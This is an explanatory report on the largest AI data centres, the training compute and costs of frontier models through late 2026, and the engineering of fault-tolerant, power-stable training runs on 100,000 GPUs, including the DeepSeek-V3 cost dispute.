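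The table shows each site's first large phase and Epoch AI's estimates from the end of November 2026, except for Colossus 1, whose later figures date from March 2025.

| Site (owner; user) | First large phase, in H100-equivalents | Chips | Later H100-equivalents | Later power | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 (xAI) | September 2024: 100,000 | 200,000 H100s and H200s | 200,000 | 300 MW with cooling | $7 billion, hardware only |
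| New Carlisle (Amazon; Anthropic) | June 2025: 300,000 | Trainium | 818,000 | 1,037 MW IT | $39 billion |
| Abilene (Oracle; OpenAI) | September 2025: 127,000 | About 400,000 Nvidia B200s and B300s | 1,019,000 | 824 MW IT | $31 billion |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft; OpenAI and Microsoft) | October 2025: 370,000 | Nvidia | 769,000 | 636 MW IT | $24 billion |
| Prometheus (Meta) | October 2025: 92,000 | Nvidia | 770,000 | 676 MW IT | $26 billion |
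| Colossus 2 (SpaceX; Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceX) | October 2025: 278,000 | About 580,000 Nvidia B200s and B300s | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW IT | $47 billion |

Epoch AI estimates the cost of every site at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. Apart from the first, the cost figures therefore contain no information about the individual sites.

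SpaceX's accounts can be used to check that rate. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* (2026), a draft of the filing said the first two clusters at Colossus 2 cost $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. This figure must exclude the chips, which cost roughly ten times as much. SpaceX removed the figure from a later draft. If it is right, Epoch AI's estimate for those clusters is about a third too high.

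The same filing supports the outside estimates of size. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) adds up the chips and power listed in the filing and gets 946 megawatts of IT power for June 2026. It also estimates about 850 megawatts from a count of cooling equipment and about 900 from a count of gas turbines.

Colossus 2 also shows how fast a company can build when it doesn't wait for a grid connection. Contractors began clearing land beside an existing building in February 2025, and the first 110,000 chips were running by October. xAI powered them with gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the typical build time for a gigawatt-scale site at about two years.

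### Announced dates and observed dates

Abilene has the best-documented timeline. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) compares images of each building with the companies' announcements at the time. The gap between announcement and operation was usually a few months.

OpenAI said that Oracle began delivering racks of GB200s in June 2025. The first building was probably not in full operation until late September. On 30 September, Crusoe announced that the first phase of two buildings was live. A satellite image from 26 September shows neatly parked cars beside Building 1 but trucks and construction equipment beside Building 2. Epoch AI thinks Building 2 did not fully open until around Christmas.

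Outside observers made the opposite mistake the next spring. Buildings 3 and 4 looked finished in March 2026, and Epoch AI had put their opening at 1 April. On 22 April Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were in operation, only two buildings' worth, and Epoch AI moved its date to late May. Observers can see from outside when a building's cooling is ready, but the chips may not be ready for weeks or months after that.

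Oracle told investors on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, but gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI estimated a date of 1 November for those two by assuming they would take as long as Building 3 had from a similar stage. A quarter of the million H100-equivalents in the table is therefore an extrapolation.

Forecasts for other sites were too high in one case and too low in another. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Prometheus to reach a million H100-equivalents by 1 October, but its estimate at the end of November was still 770,000. In December 2025 *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would have more than double the capacity of Fairwater Atlanta by the end of 2026. Colossus 2 has about four times the capacity Fairwater had when the forecast was made.

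Companies also change their plans. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that OpenAI intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took the neighbouring 900-megawatt site instead.

### How much compute the 2025 models used

Estimates of training compute are less certain than estimates of site size, because photographs don't show what a cluster is working on. Epoch AI bases its compute estimates on chip counts and training time where it can, or on the model's parameter count and amount of training data. If a developer has revealed neither, it uses the model's test scores.

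| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 | Chips and duration |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 | Chips, duration and xAI's statements |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3 | Test scores; probably too low |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Announced April 2025 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 | Parameters and data; preliminary |
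| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 24 | Epoch AI's list of key findings |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No figure; probably less than GPT-4.5 | | Spending and training methods |

The Grok 3 figure is consistent with what observers know of Colossus. Over the 168 days between the two dates in Epoch AI's series, 100,000 H100s would have needed to run at 32% of their 16-bit peak to reach that figure. This is at the low end of normal utilisation, but the run must have ended before the model's release, so xAI probably also used some of the second 100,000 chips or did part of the computation with 8-bit numbers.

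GPT-4.5's training compute is the hardest to estimate. To estimate compute from test scores, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the unknown model's score. It repeats this for several tests and takes the median. On models with known compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. A fivefold error in either direction would put GPT-4.5 anywhere from 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

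Other evidence favours the upper part of that range. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying the project was "aiming for another 10x jump" and needed more chips than any one cluster had. If Tootoonchian meant ten times GPT-4's raw compute, the run took about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) guesses that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, which is hard to reconcile with an eightfold difference in compute.

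### Why GPT-5 used less

Earlier numbered GPT models each took about 100 times the compute of the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI instead chose a smaller model and put more effort into post-training, which includes reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI gives a simplified example with round numbers. Until 2024, a lab might have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning techniques, a lab could get the same performance by spending only $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data and varies from test to test.

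Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 or a larger model. Reinforcement learning on a big model requires slow, costly experiments and many suitable tasks, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as "a big disaster".

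GPT-5's final training run was therefore cheaper, even though OpenAI's research programme had grown. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The comparison also depends on what counts as part of a run. If a lab uses a large model to write training data for a small one, it is debatable whether the large model's training compute should count towards the small one's total.

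Epoch AI expected the saving in compute to be temporary. By one estimate, labs were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would equal it after eight months, and any increase after that would raise the total substantially. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5.

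The long-run trend is steeper than these releases suggest. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. It calculates that trend from models that ranked in the top five by compute when they were released, which are often not the best-performing models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. The record for training compute also grew more slowly than the trend, rising 24-fold in the 28 months from GPT-4 to Grok 4, or about 3.9-fold a year.

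### The largest known run and site in late 2026

Grok 4 was still the largest training run on Epoch AI's list of key findings in September 2026, more than a year after its release. The largest run to date is very probably bigger. If training compute had grown fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, and companies now have sites that could do a run of that size. If all of Colossus 2 trained one model for 100 days, at 35% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, it would complete about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

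Colossus 2 is the largest known site by both computing capacity and power, though it took the lead in power only recently. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed New Carlisle ahead of it, with 1,037 megawatts to Colossus 2's 946. Larger sites are under construction. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach almost 2.3 gigawatts of IT power later that year.

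The record of known sites is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in it are in the United States, and analysts easily miss sites under 100 megawatts.

The ranking also depends on which buildings count as one site. Epoch AI usually groups buildings less than 10 kilometres apart, while SemiAnalysis groups whole regions. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that SemiAnalysis's top two sites were Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus, each spread over several campuses. Epoch AI lists Google's campuses at Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs separately. Together, these three campuses had about 380,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2026, half as many as Prometheus. The wider definition may be better for training, since OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across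 several clusters.

More often, a run uses far less than a whole site. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company clusters were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs needed. Companies can divide a site among many jobs and several customers. Colossus 2 has three known users, including Anthropic, which rents capacity there, but their shares of the capacity are not public.

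Satellite images also can't show whether a data center is being used for training or inference. OpenAI could use all eight buildings at Abilene to train one model or to run ChatGPT, and the chillers outside would look the same.

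## Engineering reports: running 100,000 chips as one machine

Engineers at Meta, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have published papers about their largest training jobs. The papers cover what satellite images can't show, such as how a job uses the chips, how often it fails and how much of the time the chips do useful work.

### Dividing one job among thousands of chips

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a 405-billion-parameter model on 16,384 H100s, explains how the company divided the work. For most of the run it combined three methods:

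- **Tensor parallelism** splits each matrix. The eight GPUs in a server each hold a slice of every matrix in their layers, multiply the data by that slice and combine their partial results.
- **Pipeline parallelism** splits the model by layers. Each of 16 servers held about eight of the model's 126 layers and passed its output to the next, so 128 GPUs together held one copy of the model.
- **Data parallelism** splits the training text. Meta ran 128 of these 128-GPU groups side by side on different passages.

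One training step then went as follows:

1. Each group took 16 passages of 8,192 tokens, which made about 17 million tokens in all.
2. The passages went forward through the 16 servers, and the corrections to the parameters came back the other way.
3. All the groups added their corrections together, so that every copy of the model would change in the same way.
4. The GPUs updated the parameters and started the next step.

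GPUs in a pipeline have to wait for one another, because the last server sits idle until the first passage reaches it. With 16 servers and 16 passages sent one after another, each server's idle time would be 15/16 of its working time. Engineers shorten the wait by giving each server several separate blocks of layers. With four blocks, idle time falls to 15/64 of working time.

The groups also can't add up their corrections until the slowest has finished, so a single overheating GPU or congested link delays every group. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) cites evidence that such faults can cut a job's speed by tens of percent for anything from tens of seconds to hours. Llama 3's training speed also varied by 1% to 2% over the day because the GPUs slowed down in the midday heat.

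Adding chips made each one slightly less productive. Utilisation fell from 43% on 8,192 GPUs to 41% on 16,384 because Meta kept the batch the same size, so each group of GPUs had half as many passages to work on.

### Failures and restarts

In an ordinary training job, one broken GPU stops all the others. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions to the Llama 3 run in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of them. At the same rate per chip, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 30 minutes.

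The training program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and everything else it needs to resume. After a failure, the system replaces the faulty machine, loads the last checkpoint onto every GPU and repeats the work done since it was saved. More than 90% of the time in Llama 3's training run still went to useful training, and only three of the interruptions required significant manual work.

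*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), another Meta paper, reports that restarts become a much bigger problem at that scale. Finding replacement machines can take five minutes if the job gives up all its GPUs and requests them again, though keeping a few spare machines on standby removes most of that delay. Reconnecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds, while reconnecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

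Altogether, a restart took up to 10 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at this scale, so a 10-minute restart would leave 8 minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%. The useful share would be lower still, because each failure also forces the program to repeat any training done since the last checkpoint. With a checkpoint every five minutes, that would average two and a half minutes per failure and reduce the useful share to about 31%.

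To keep one failure from stopping the whole job, the engineers divided 98,304 H100s into 12 replicas of 8,192, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its replica stops, and the other 11 keep training. Once repaired, the replica copies the current parameters from a healthy replica while the healthy one works on the next step. At the end of that step, the repaired replica contributes a correction of zero, which leaves the total unchanged, and from then on it holds the same model as the others.

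With this method, Salpekar and colleagues calculate that the whole job stalls for 3 minutes per failure and runs on 11 replicas for another 7:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

The full-scale test went less well. The job stalled for about three minutes when the engineers shut down a replica and another 100 seconds when it rejoined, which would give about 72%. The engineers traced 90 seconds of the delay to two software faults and found fixes for both, but had not yet repeated the test. They also found that the interruptions had no lasting effect on the finished model, but they checked this only on small models trained with 256 GPUs.

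The share of time left for training depends as much on the failure rate as on the method. On a job with about 32,000 GPUs, Meta measured 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, that rate implies a failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, which is hard to reconcile with the 18 minutes given in the same paper. With a failure every 50 minutes, ordinary restarts would leave 80% of the time for training, and replicas would raise that to about 93%.

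Google used a similar approach for a real model. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), by Google's Gemini Team, reports that hardware failed several times an hour. The system dropped the affected group of chips and continued at about 97% of full speed. Each interruption lasted tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports the results of a job at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The table compares them with the results above.

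| Job | Chips | Share of time spent training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, over three months | 9,600 GPUs | 97% | *The Ghost in the Datacenter* |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s | Over 90% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Later Meta job | About 32,000 GPUs | 95% to 97% | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 | Several groups of 8,960 TPUs | 93.4% | *Gemini 2.5* |
| Meta, restarting the whole job | 100,000 GPUs | 44% (calculated) | Salpekar and colleagues |
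| Meta, restarting one replica | 100,000 GPUs | 80% (calculated) | Salpekar and colleagues |

The percentages don't all measure the same thing. Google's 93.4% is the share of time its chips spent computing, but about 4.5% of the steps they computed were repeats or steps that engineers later discarded while fixing problems with the model. Excluding those steps gives about 89%.

Some faults don't stop the job. In silent data corruption, a chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. Meta traced 37 interruptions on its 32,000-GPU job to seven servers, after investigations that took from several hours to several days. Google now repeats any suspicious step immediately and compares the results. During the Gemini 2.5 run, it repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed corruption.

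### The network

GPUs in different servers communicate through switches, devices that forward data towards its destination. No switch has enough ports for thousands of GPUs, so builders arrange switches in layers. In Meta's Llama 3 cluster, the bottom layer connected the 16 GPUs in each rack, the middle layer joined 192 racks into a group, and the top layer joined eight groups, for a total of about 24,000 GPUs. To save money, builders often give the top layer less capacity than the GPUs could use. Meta's top layer had a seventh of the capacity needed for all the GPUs to communicate across it at full speed.

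Meta had to connect several buildings to link more than 100,000 GPUs. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network and software that Meta developed for Llama 4. The network's top layer and the links between buildings now had about a third of full capacity. Delay still increased sharply with distance. Compared with two GPUs in the same rack, it was 7 times as long between racks, 15 times as long between zones of a building and 30 times as long between buildings.

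Engineers therefore assign each kind of parallelism to a suitable part of the network. Tensor parallelism needs constant, rapid exchanges, so it stays on the fast links between neighbouring GPUs. Pipeline parallelism can run between racks. Data parallelism can run between buildings, because the groups combine their corrections only once per step and can do much of this combining while still computing. With these arrangements and better software, Si and colleagues made each Llama 4 training step up to 12% faster.

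Builders must also choose between two networking standards. InfiniBand comes from scientific supercomputing, and Nvidia is its main supplier. Ethernet, the usual data-centre standard, has many suppliers but needs careful tuning to prevent congestion when thousands of GPUs send data at once. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model over Ethernet and smaller ones over InfiniBand, and tuned both networks to perform equally well. xAI chose Nvidia's version of Ethernet for Colossus, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*.

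OpenAI and Microsoft also use Ethernet in their largest training clusters. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes how they reduced the number of switch layers. A current switch can have 64 ports at 800 gigabits a second, and three layers of these connect at most 65,536 GPUs. The same switch can instead have 512 ports at 100 gigabits a second. If each GPU's connection is split into eight slower ones, each on a separate parallel network, two layers are enough for 131,072 GPUs. This takes three-fifths as many switches as a three-layer network.

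The system spreads each transfer over a hundred or more paths and stops using any path that loses data. In one production job on 50,000 GB200 GPUs, a faulty optical component repeatedly cut four links. The job slowed by about 25% for a minute, then recovered without restarting. During another job, on 75,000 GPUs, operators rebooted four switches while training continued. The 50,000 GB200s are equivalent to about 125,000 H100s by Epoch AI's conversion, so this is first-hand evidence of a single job on that scale.

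It is less clear how much the new system improved on ordinary Ethernet. Araujo and colleagues had no large cluster on which to compare the two directly, so they used small test systems, one with 64 GPUs. The paper also has co-authors at Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which sell the equipment.

### Whether Colossus was one cluster

Kennedy described four halls with about 25,000 GPUs each in a sponsored tour of Colossus in 2024. According to rumours, xAI had not designed the halls to work as a single system, which would limit the largest job to a quarter of the cluster's advertised size.

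Chips in separate halls can still run as one machine, as Meta's did in its 98,304-GPU test across four buildings. The links between halls must be able to carry the exchange of corrections at the end of each training step, and xAI hasn't published whether its links can.

The estimated training compute of Grok 3 suggests that xAI used several halls together. At 35% utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic, one hall would have completed about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the 168 days before the second half of Colossus opened. That is less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for the model, and 8-bit arithmetic would have closed only part of the gap. The evidence is weak because Epoch AI's estimate relies partly on xAI's own statements.

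"One cluster" usually means all the chips on a campus, so it doesn't necessarily mean that they can train one model together. Only a job that has run on all of them proves that they can.

### Power swings

Because the GPUs work in step, their power use rises and falls together. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains that a GPU draws nearly its maximum power while computing and can fall close to its idle level while exchanging data. Across a large job, the difference can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. In the job the engineers measured, most of the variation happened between 0.2 and 3 times a second.

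Power plants can't follow changes this fast. The greater danger is resonance, in which power swings at the natural frequency of a transmission line or turbine shaft can build up until they damage equipment. Choukse and colleagues cite an incident in January 2019, when a faulty generating unit in Florida caused oscillations of about 200 megawatts that stopped only when operators disconnected the unit. The incident did no serious harm, but the researchers warn that large training jobs could produce bigger swings.

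They compare three remedies:

- **Filler work.** Software gives the GPUs pointless matrix multiplications whenever their activity drops. This needs no new hardware and slowed the test job by less than 5%, but it wastes electricity, and a fault in the filler program can crash the training job.
- **Power limits in the chip.** GB200s can keep their power use above a set floor and limit how fast it changes. In a simulation with the floor at 90% of maximum power, the job used 10.5% more energy. Short peaks above the nominal maximum still left a range of about 20%, too wide for a utility that allows a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts.
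- **Energy storage in each rack.** Storage units charge while the GPUs communicate and discharge while they compute. This wastes little energy but costs more, and storing enough for the start and end of a whole job would take a great deal of space.

Choukse and colleagues recommend combining rack storage with one or both of the other methods. They call the expected life of the chip's built-in feature reasonable compared with the five years a GPU typically serves, but Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts it at one to two years, depending on use. Both sources have a commercial interest, since Nvidia makes the chips and Oracle was presenting its own filler software.

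These protections also take time away from training. OpenAI starts its large jobs slowly to avoid destabilising the grid, and Meta's power-smoothing software caused 45 seconds of the stall in its 98,304-GPU test.

### Training across several sites

The same division of work lets a company train one model at more than one site. Google did so for the largest model in its first Gemini family, as *Gemini* (2023) reports, and again for Gemini 2.5. Each site trains its own copies of the model, and the sites combine their corrections at every step. Neither report gives the distance between the data centres, which could be adjacent or hundreds of kilometres apart.

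To train GPT-4.5 across several clusters, OpenAI also had to change the software it had used for GPT-4. According to OpenAI's Amin Tootoonchian (quoted by Lockwood), one change was to how the system managed the job's state, meaning the parameters and other data the job needs to continue.

Distance need not rule this out, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 12 replicas train a model with two trillion parameters and store each correction in two bytes. With Meta's ring method, in which each replica exchanges data only with its two neighbours, every replica sends about 7 terabytes per step. Over a 20-second step, that is about 3 terabits a second, the combined capacity of seven or eight ordinary GPU network connections. A signal takes only about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. The links would need spare capacity because the data comes in bursts, and a failed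 link could hold up every site.

### What lost time costs

A company pays for its chips whether or not they do useful work. Suppose 100,000 GPUs cost an illustrative $2 an hour each, and a run needs 100 days of uninterrupted training. Without interruptions, the run would cost $480 million. If the GPUs train 80% of the time, the run takes 125 days and costs $600 million. At 44%, it takes 227 days and costs $1.09 billion, so each useful FLOP costs 1.8 times as much as at 80%.

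Utilisation figures leave out this loss if they cover only the time when a job is running. Between failures, Meta's 98,304 GPUs reached about 45% of their 16-bit peak, slightly more than Llama 3's training run reached on a sixth as many. Including the lost time reduces this to 36% with separate replicas and to 20% with ordinary restarts. The usual assumption of 35% for a 100,000-chip run is therefore realistic only if the company has largely solved the restart problem.

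The published figures probably make large runs look cheaper than they are. The papers are first-hand but selective, and most present a solution that worked. Google doesn't report the total number of chips in the Gemini 2.5 run or how long it lasted. Araujo and colleagues describe how individual jobs survived faults but don't give the overall share of time lost. Abandoned runs also use chip time, and companies rarely publish papers about them.

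## Estimates of what one training run costs

Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's training hardware cost $800 million to buy and that the final run cost $40 million. Both figures are defensible as the cost of training the model. A company renting the same chips would have paid some other amount. Many public arguments about training costs arise because people compare different kinds of figures.

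### One run priced three ways

Take again a run on 100,000 H100s for 100 days. The prices below are illustrative round numbers, not what any company paid.

Suppose each GPU costs $40,000 installed, including its share of the server, and the network between servers adds 23%. Buying the cluster then costs:

100,000 × $40,000 × 1.23 ≈ $4.9 billion

The run uses up only 100 days of the chips' working life. If the owner spreads the purchase price evenly over four years, or 1,460 days, the run's share is:

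$4.92 billion × 100 / 1,460 ≈ $340 million

Electricity adds about $24 million if the cluster draws 125 megawatts on average and the owner pays 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. This brings the total amortised cost to about $360 million.

A tenant pays by the chip-hour. The run takes 240 million of them, so at $2 each the rent is $480 million.

The purchase price limits who can enter the business, because a company that wants its own cluster needs $4.9 billion before it can train anything. The amortised cost is the right figure for an owner who keeps the chips busy for the other 1,360 days. If the chips sit idle after the run, the run has cost the owner much more. Rent is higher than the amortised cost because it also covers the building, staff, loan interest, hours when nobody rents the chips, and the cloud company's profit. At $2 an hour, a chip rented without a break for four years brings in about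 $70,000, compared with the $49,200 it costs to buy.

The amortised cost also depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful, and companies disagree about that. If the purchase price were spread over three years instead of four, the run's share would be about $450 million. Over six years, it would be $225 million.

### The standard cost model

Cottier and colleagues' method is the usual basis for published estimates. Instead of assuming a fixed working life, they tied a chip's loss of value to progress in hardware, because an old chip is worth less once a new one can do the same work for less money. Computing power per dollar had been growing by a factor of about 1.38 a year, so they assumed that a chip keeps 72% of its value after one year. The cost of a run is then approximately:

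value per chip at the start × chip-hours / 8,760 × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is the annual rate at which the chip loses value. By this formula, the illustrative run costs about $435 million with new chips and $315 million with year-old chips, before electricity.

The researchers collected 142 historical prices (52 purchase and 90 rental) for 24 types of chip. Where they had only the price of a bare GPU, they multiplied it by 1.64, the average ratio of server price to GPU price for three generations of Nvidia hardware. They then multiplied by 1.23 (1/0.81) to include networking, which accounts for about 19% of the cost of a complete cluster in Nvidia's reference design. To estimate the cost of electricity, they multiplied the chip-hours by the server's maximum power, the share of that maximum a server typically draws (75% for GPUs), an allowance for cooling, and the industrial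 price of power.

Google has never sold its TPUs, so the researchers had to estimate their cost differently. They used an estimate of what Nvidia's H100 costs to make to calculate a manufacturing cost of about $2,200 for a fourth-generation TPU. A GPU of equal performance would have sold for about $12,100. They took the geometric mean of the two, about $5,200. Google's runs therefore look cheap partly because Google avoids Nvidia's profit margin and partly because of the value the researchers chose within a wide range.

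The June 2024 summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, covers 45 models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released. A later version covers 41. Both estimate that the cost of a final training run has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and the later version gives a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Excluding models trained on TPUs raises the growth rate to about 3 times a year.

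On average, AI chips made up 44% of the cost of a final run, the rest of the server 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%. The researchers also estimated the cost of the whole development effort, including experiments and staff, for GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, an attempt to replicate GPT-3. Hardware made up 47–64% of that total, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%.

The staff figures are rough. The researchers counted the contributors each developer listed, assumed a typical contributor spent 20% of full-time hours on the model, and used median pay of $330,000 a year including shares. For GPT-4's 284 contributors, that comes to about $19 million a year. Excluding shares from pay lowers the staff portion of the cost to 19–33%.

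Cottier and colleagues also priced the runs at cloud rental rates. They used the list price for a three-year commitment because the quotes they requested from cloud companies were well below the advertised hourly rates. The resulting estimates were on average about twice the amortised costs but grew at nearly the same rate.

Estimates of growth rates are more reliable than estimates of any one model's cost, because an error that affects every estimate equally doesn't change the trend. For a single model trained on GPUs, the 90% range runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, which would put GPT-4 between $12 million and $160 million. The method could be checked against actual spending for only two models, both far smaller than GPT-4, and the amortised estimate was too low for both. BLOOM, an open model by a large research collaboration, cost about $1.2 million, compared with estimates of $0.8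 million amortised and $2 million at rental prices. OPT-175B cost about $2 million according to Meta's logbook, compared with estimates of $0.7 million amortised and $1.5 million at rental prices.

### Costs since GPT-4

Epoch AI has continued the series. Its cost estimates are in 2023 dollars and rounded, so the last column, calculated from them, is approximate.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Amortised cost | Cost per 10²⁴ FLOP |
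|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | $6.5 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | $1.9 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | $0.6 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | $1.3 million |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | $1.0 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | $1.0 million |

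The record cost of a training run barely changed for more than a year after GPT-4, then rose tenfold with Grok 4. Over the 28 months between the two models, it grew about threefold a year.

Grok 4 was close in size to the illustrative run. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The median cost estimate is $490 million, whether calculated from rent of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour or from depreciation plus electricity. The two calculations are not fully independent, because both use the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred from xAI's often vague public statements.

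The estimate of 246 million GPU-hours may be too low. To complete 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, the H100s would have to average 57% of their peak 16-bit speed, above the normal range of 30% to 50%. xAI may have reached that speed by doing part of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster. If it used only 16-bit arithmetic and averaged 35% of peak, the run took about 400 million GPU-hours and cost about $800 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

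As of December 2026, the highest compute estimate in Epoch AI's database was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, according to Our World in Data. Epoch AI estimates the rental cost of a run by dividing its total FLOP by the FLOP a chip achieves in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly price. At 35% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, GPT-6 Astra would have cost about $1.5 billion with 16-bit arithmetic or $750 million with 8-bit, and less on newer chips.

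In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training costs were growing 3.5-fold a year, faster than the 2.4-fold in the 2024 study. The higher rate is consistent with Epoch's other trends, since training compute growing fivefold a year and computing power per dollar growing 1.49-fold should make costs grow about 3.4-fold.

The highest known cost of a single training run hasn't grown at that rate. If it had, starting from Grok 4's $500 million, it would have reached about $1.7 billion by July 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the highest cost estimate in Epoch AI's database and finds that it was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars that month. Missing data may explain some of the shortfall, since about half of the notable models in the database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

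### The dispute over DeepSeek-V3

The best-known cost figure of this period is much smaller, at $5.576 million. The Chinese company DeepSeek calculated this cost for training a model it released in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the run used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, training the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

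The $5.576 million is therefore the rental price of the final run. According to the report, this figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one component to see how much it contributes.) It also excludes staff costs and the purchase of the cluster, which would have cost about $100 million at the illustrative price of $49,200 per GPU.

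Most people outside the field first heard the $5.6 million figure in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Many commentators compared it with the billions that American companies were spending and concluded that leading models no longer needed vast numbers of chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion.

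Some critics doubted DeepSeek's figure of $6 million, and others thought it left out too much. SemiAnalysis estimated within days that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, in servers worth about $1.6 billion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that one of its best models had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that DeepSeek therefore had not done for $6 million what cost American companies billions.

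The GPU-hours are plausible. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Finishing in 2.664 million GPU-hours required each chip to reach about 35% of its 16-bit peak, which is ordinary, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours using a different method.

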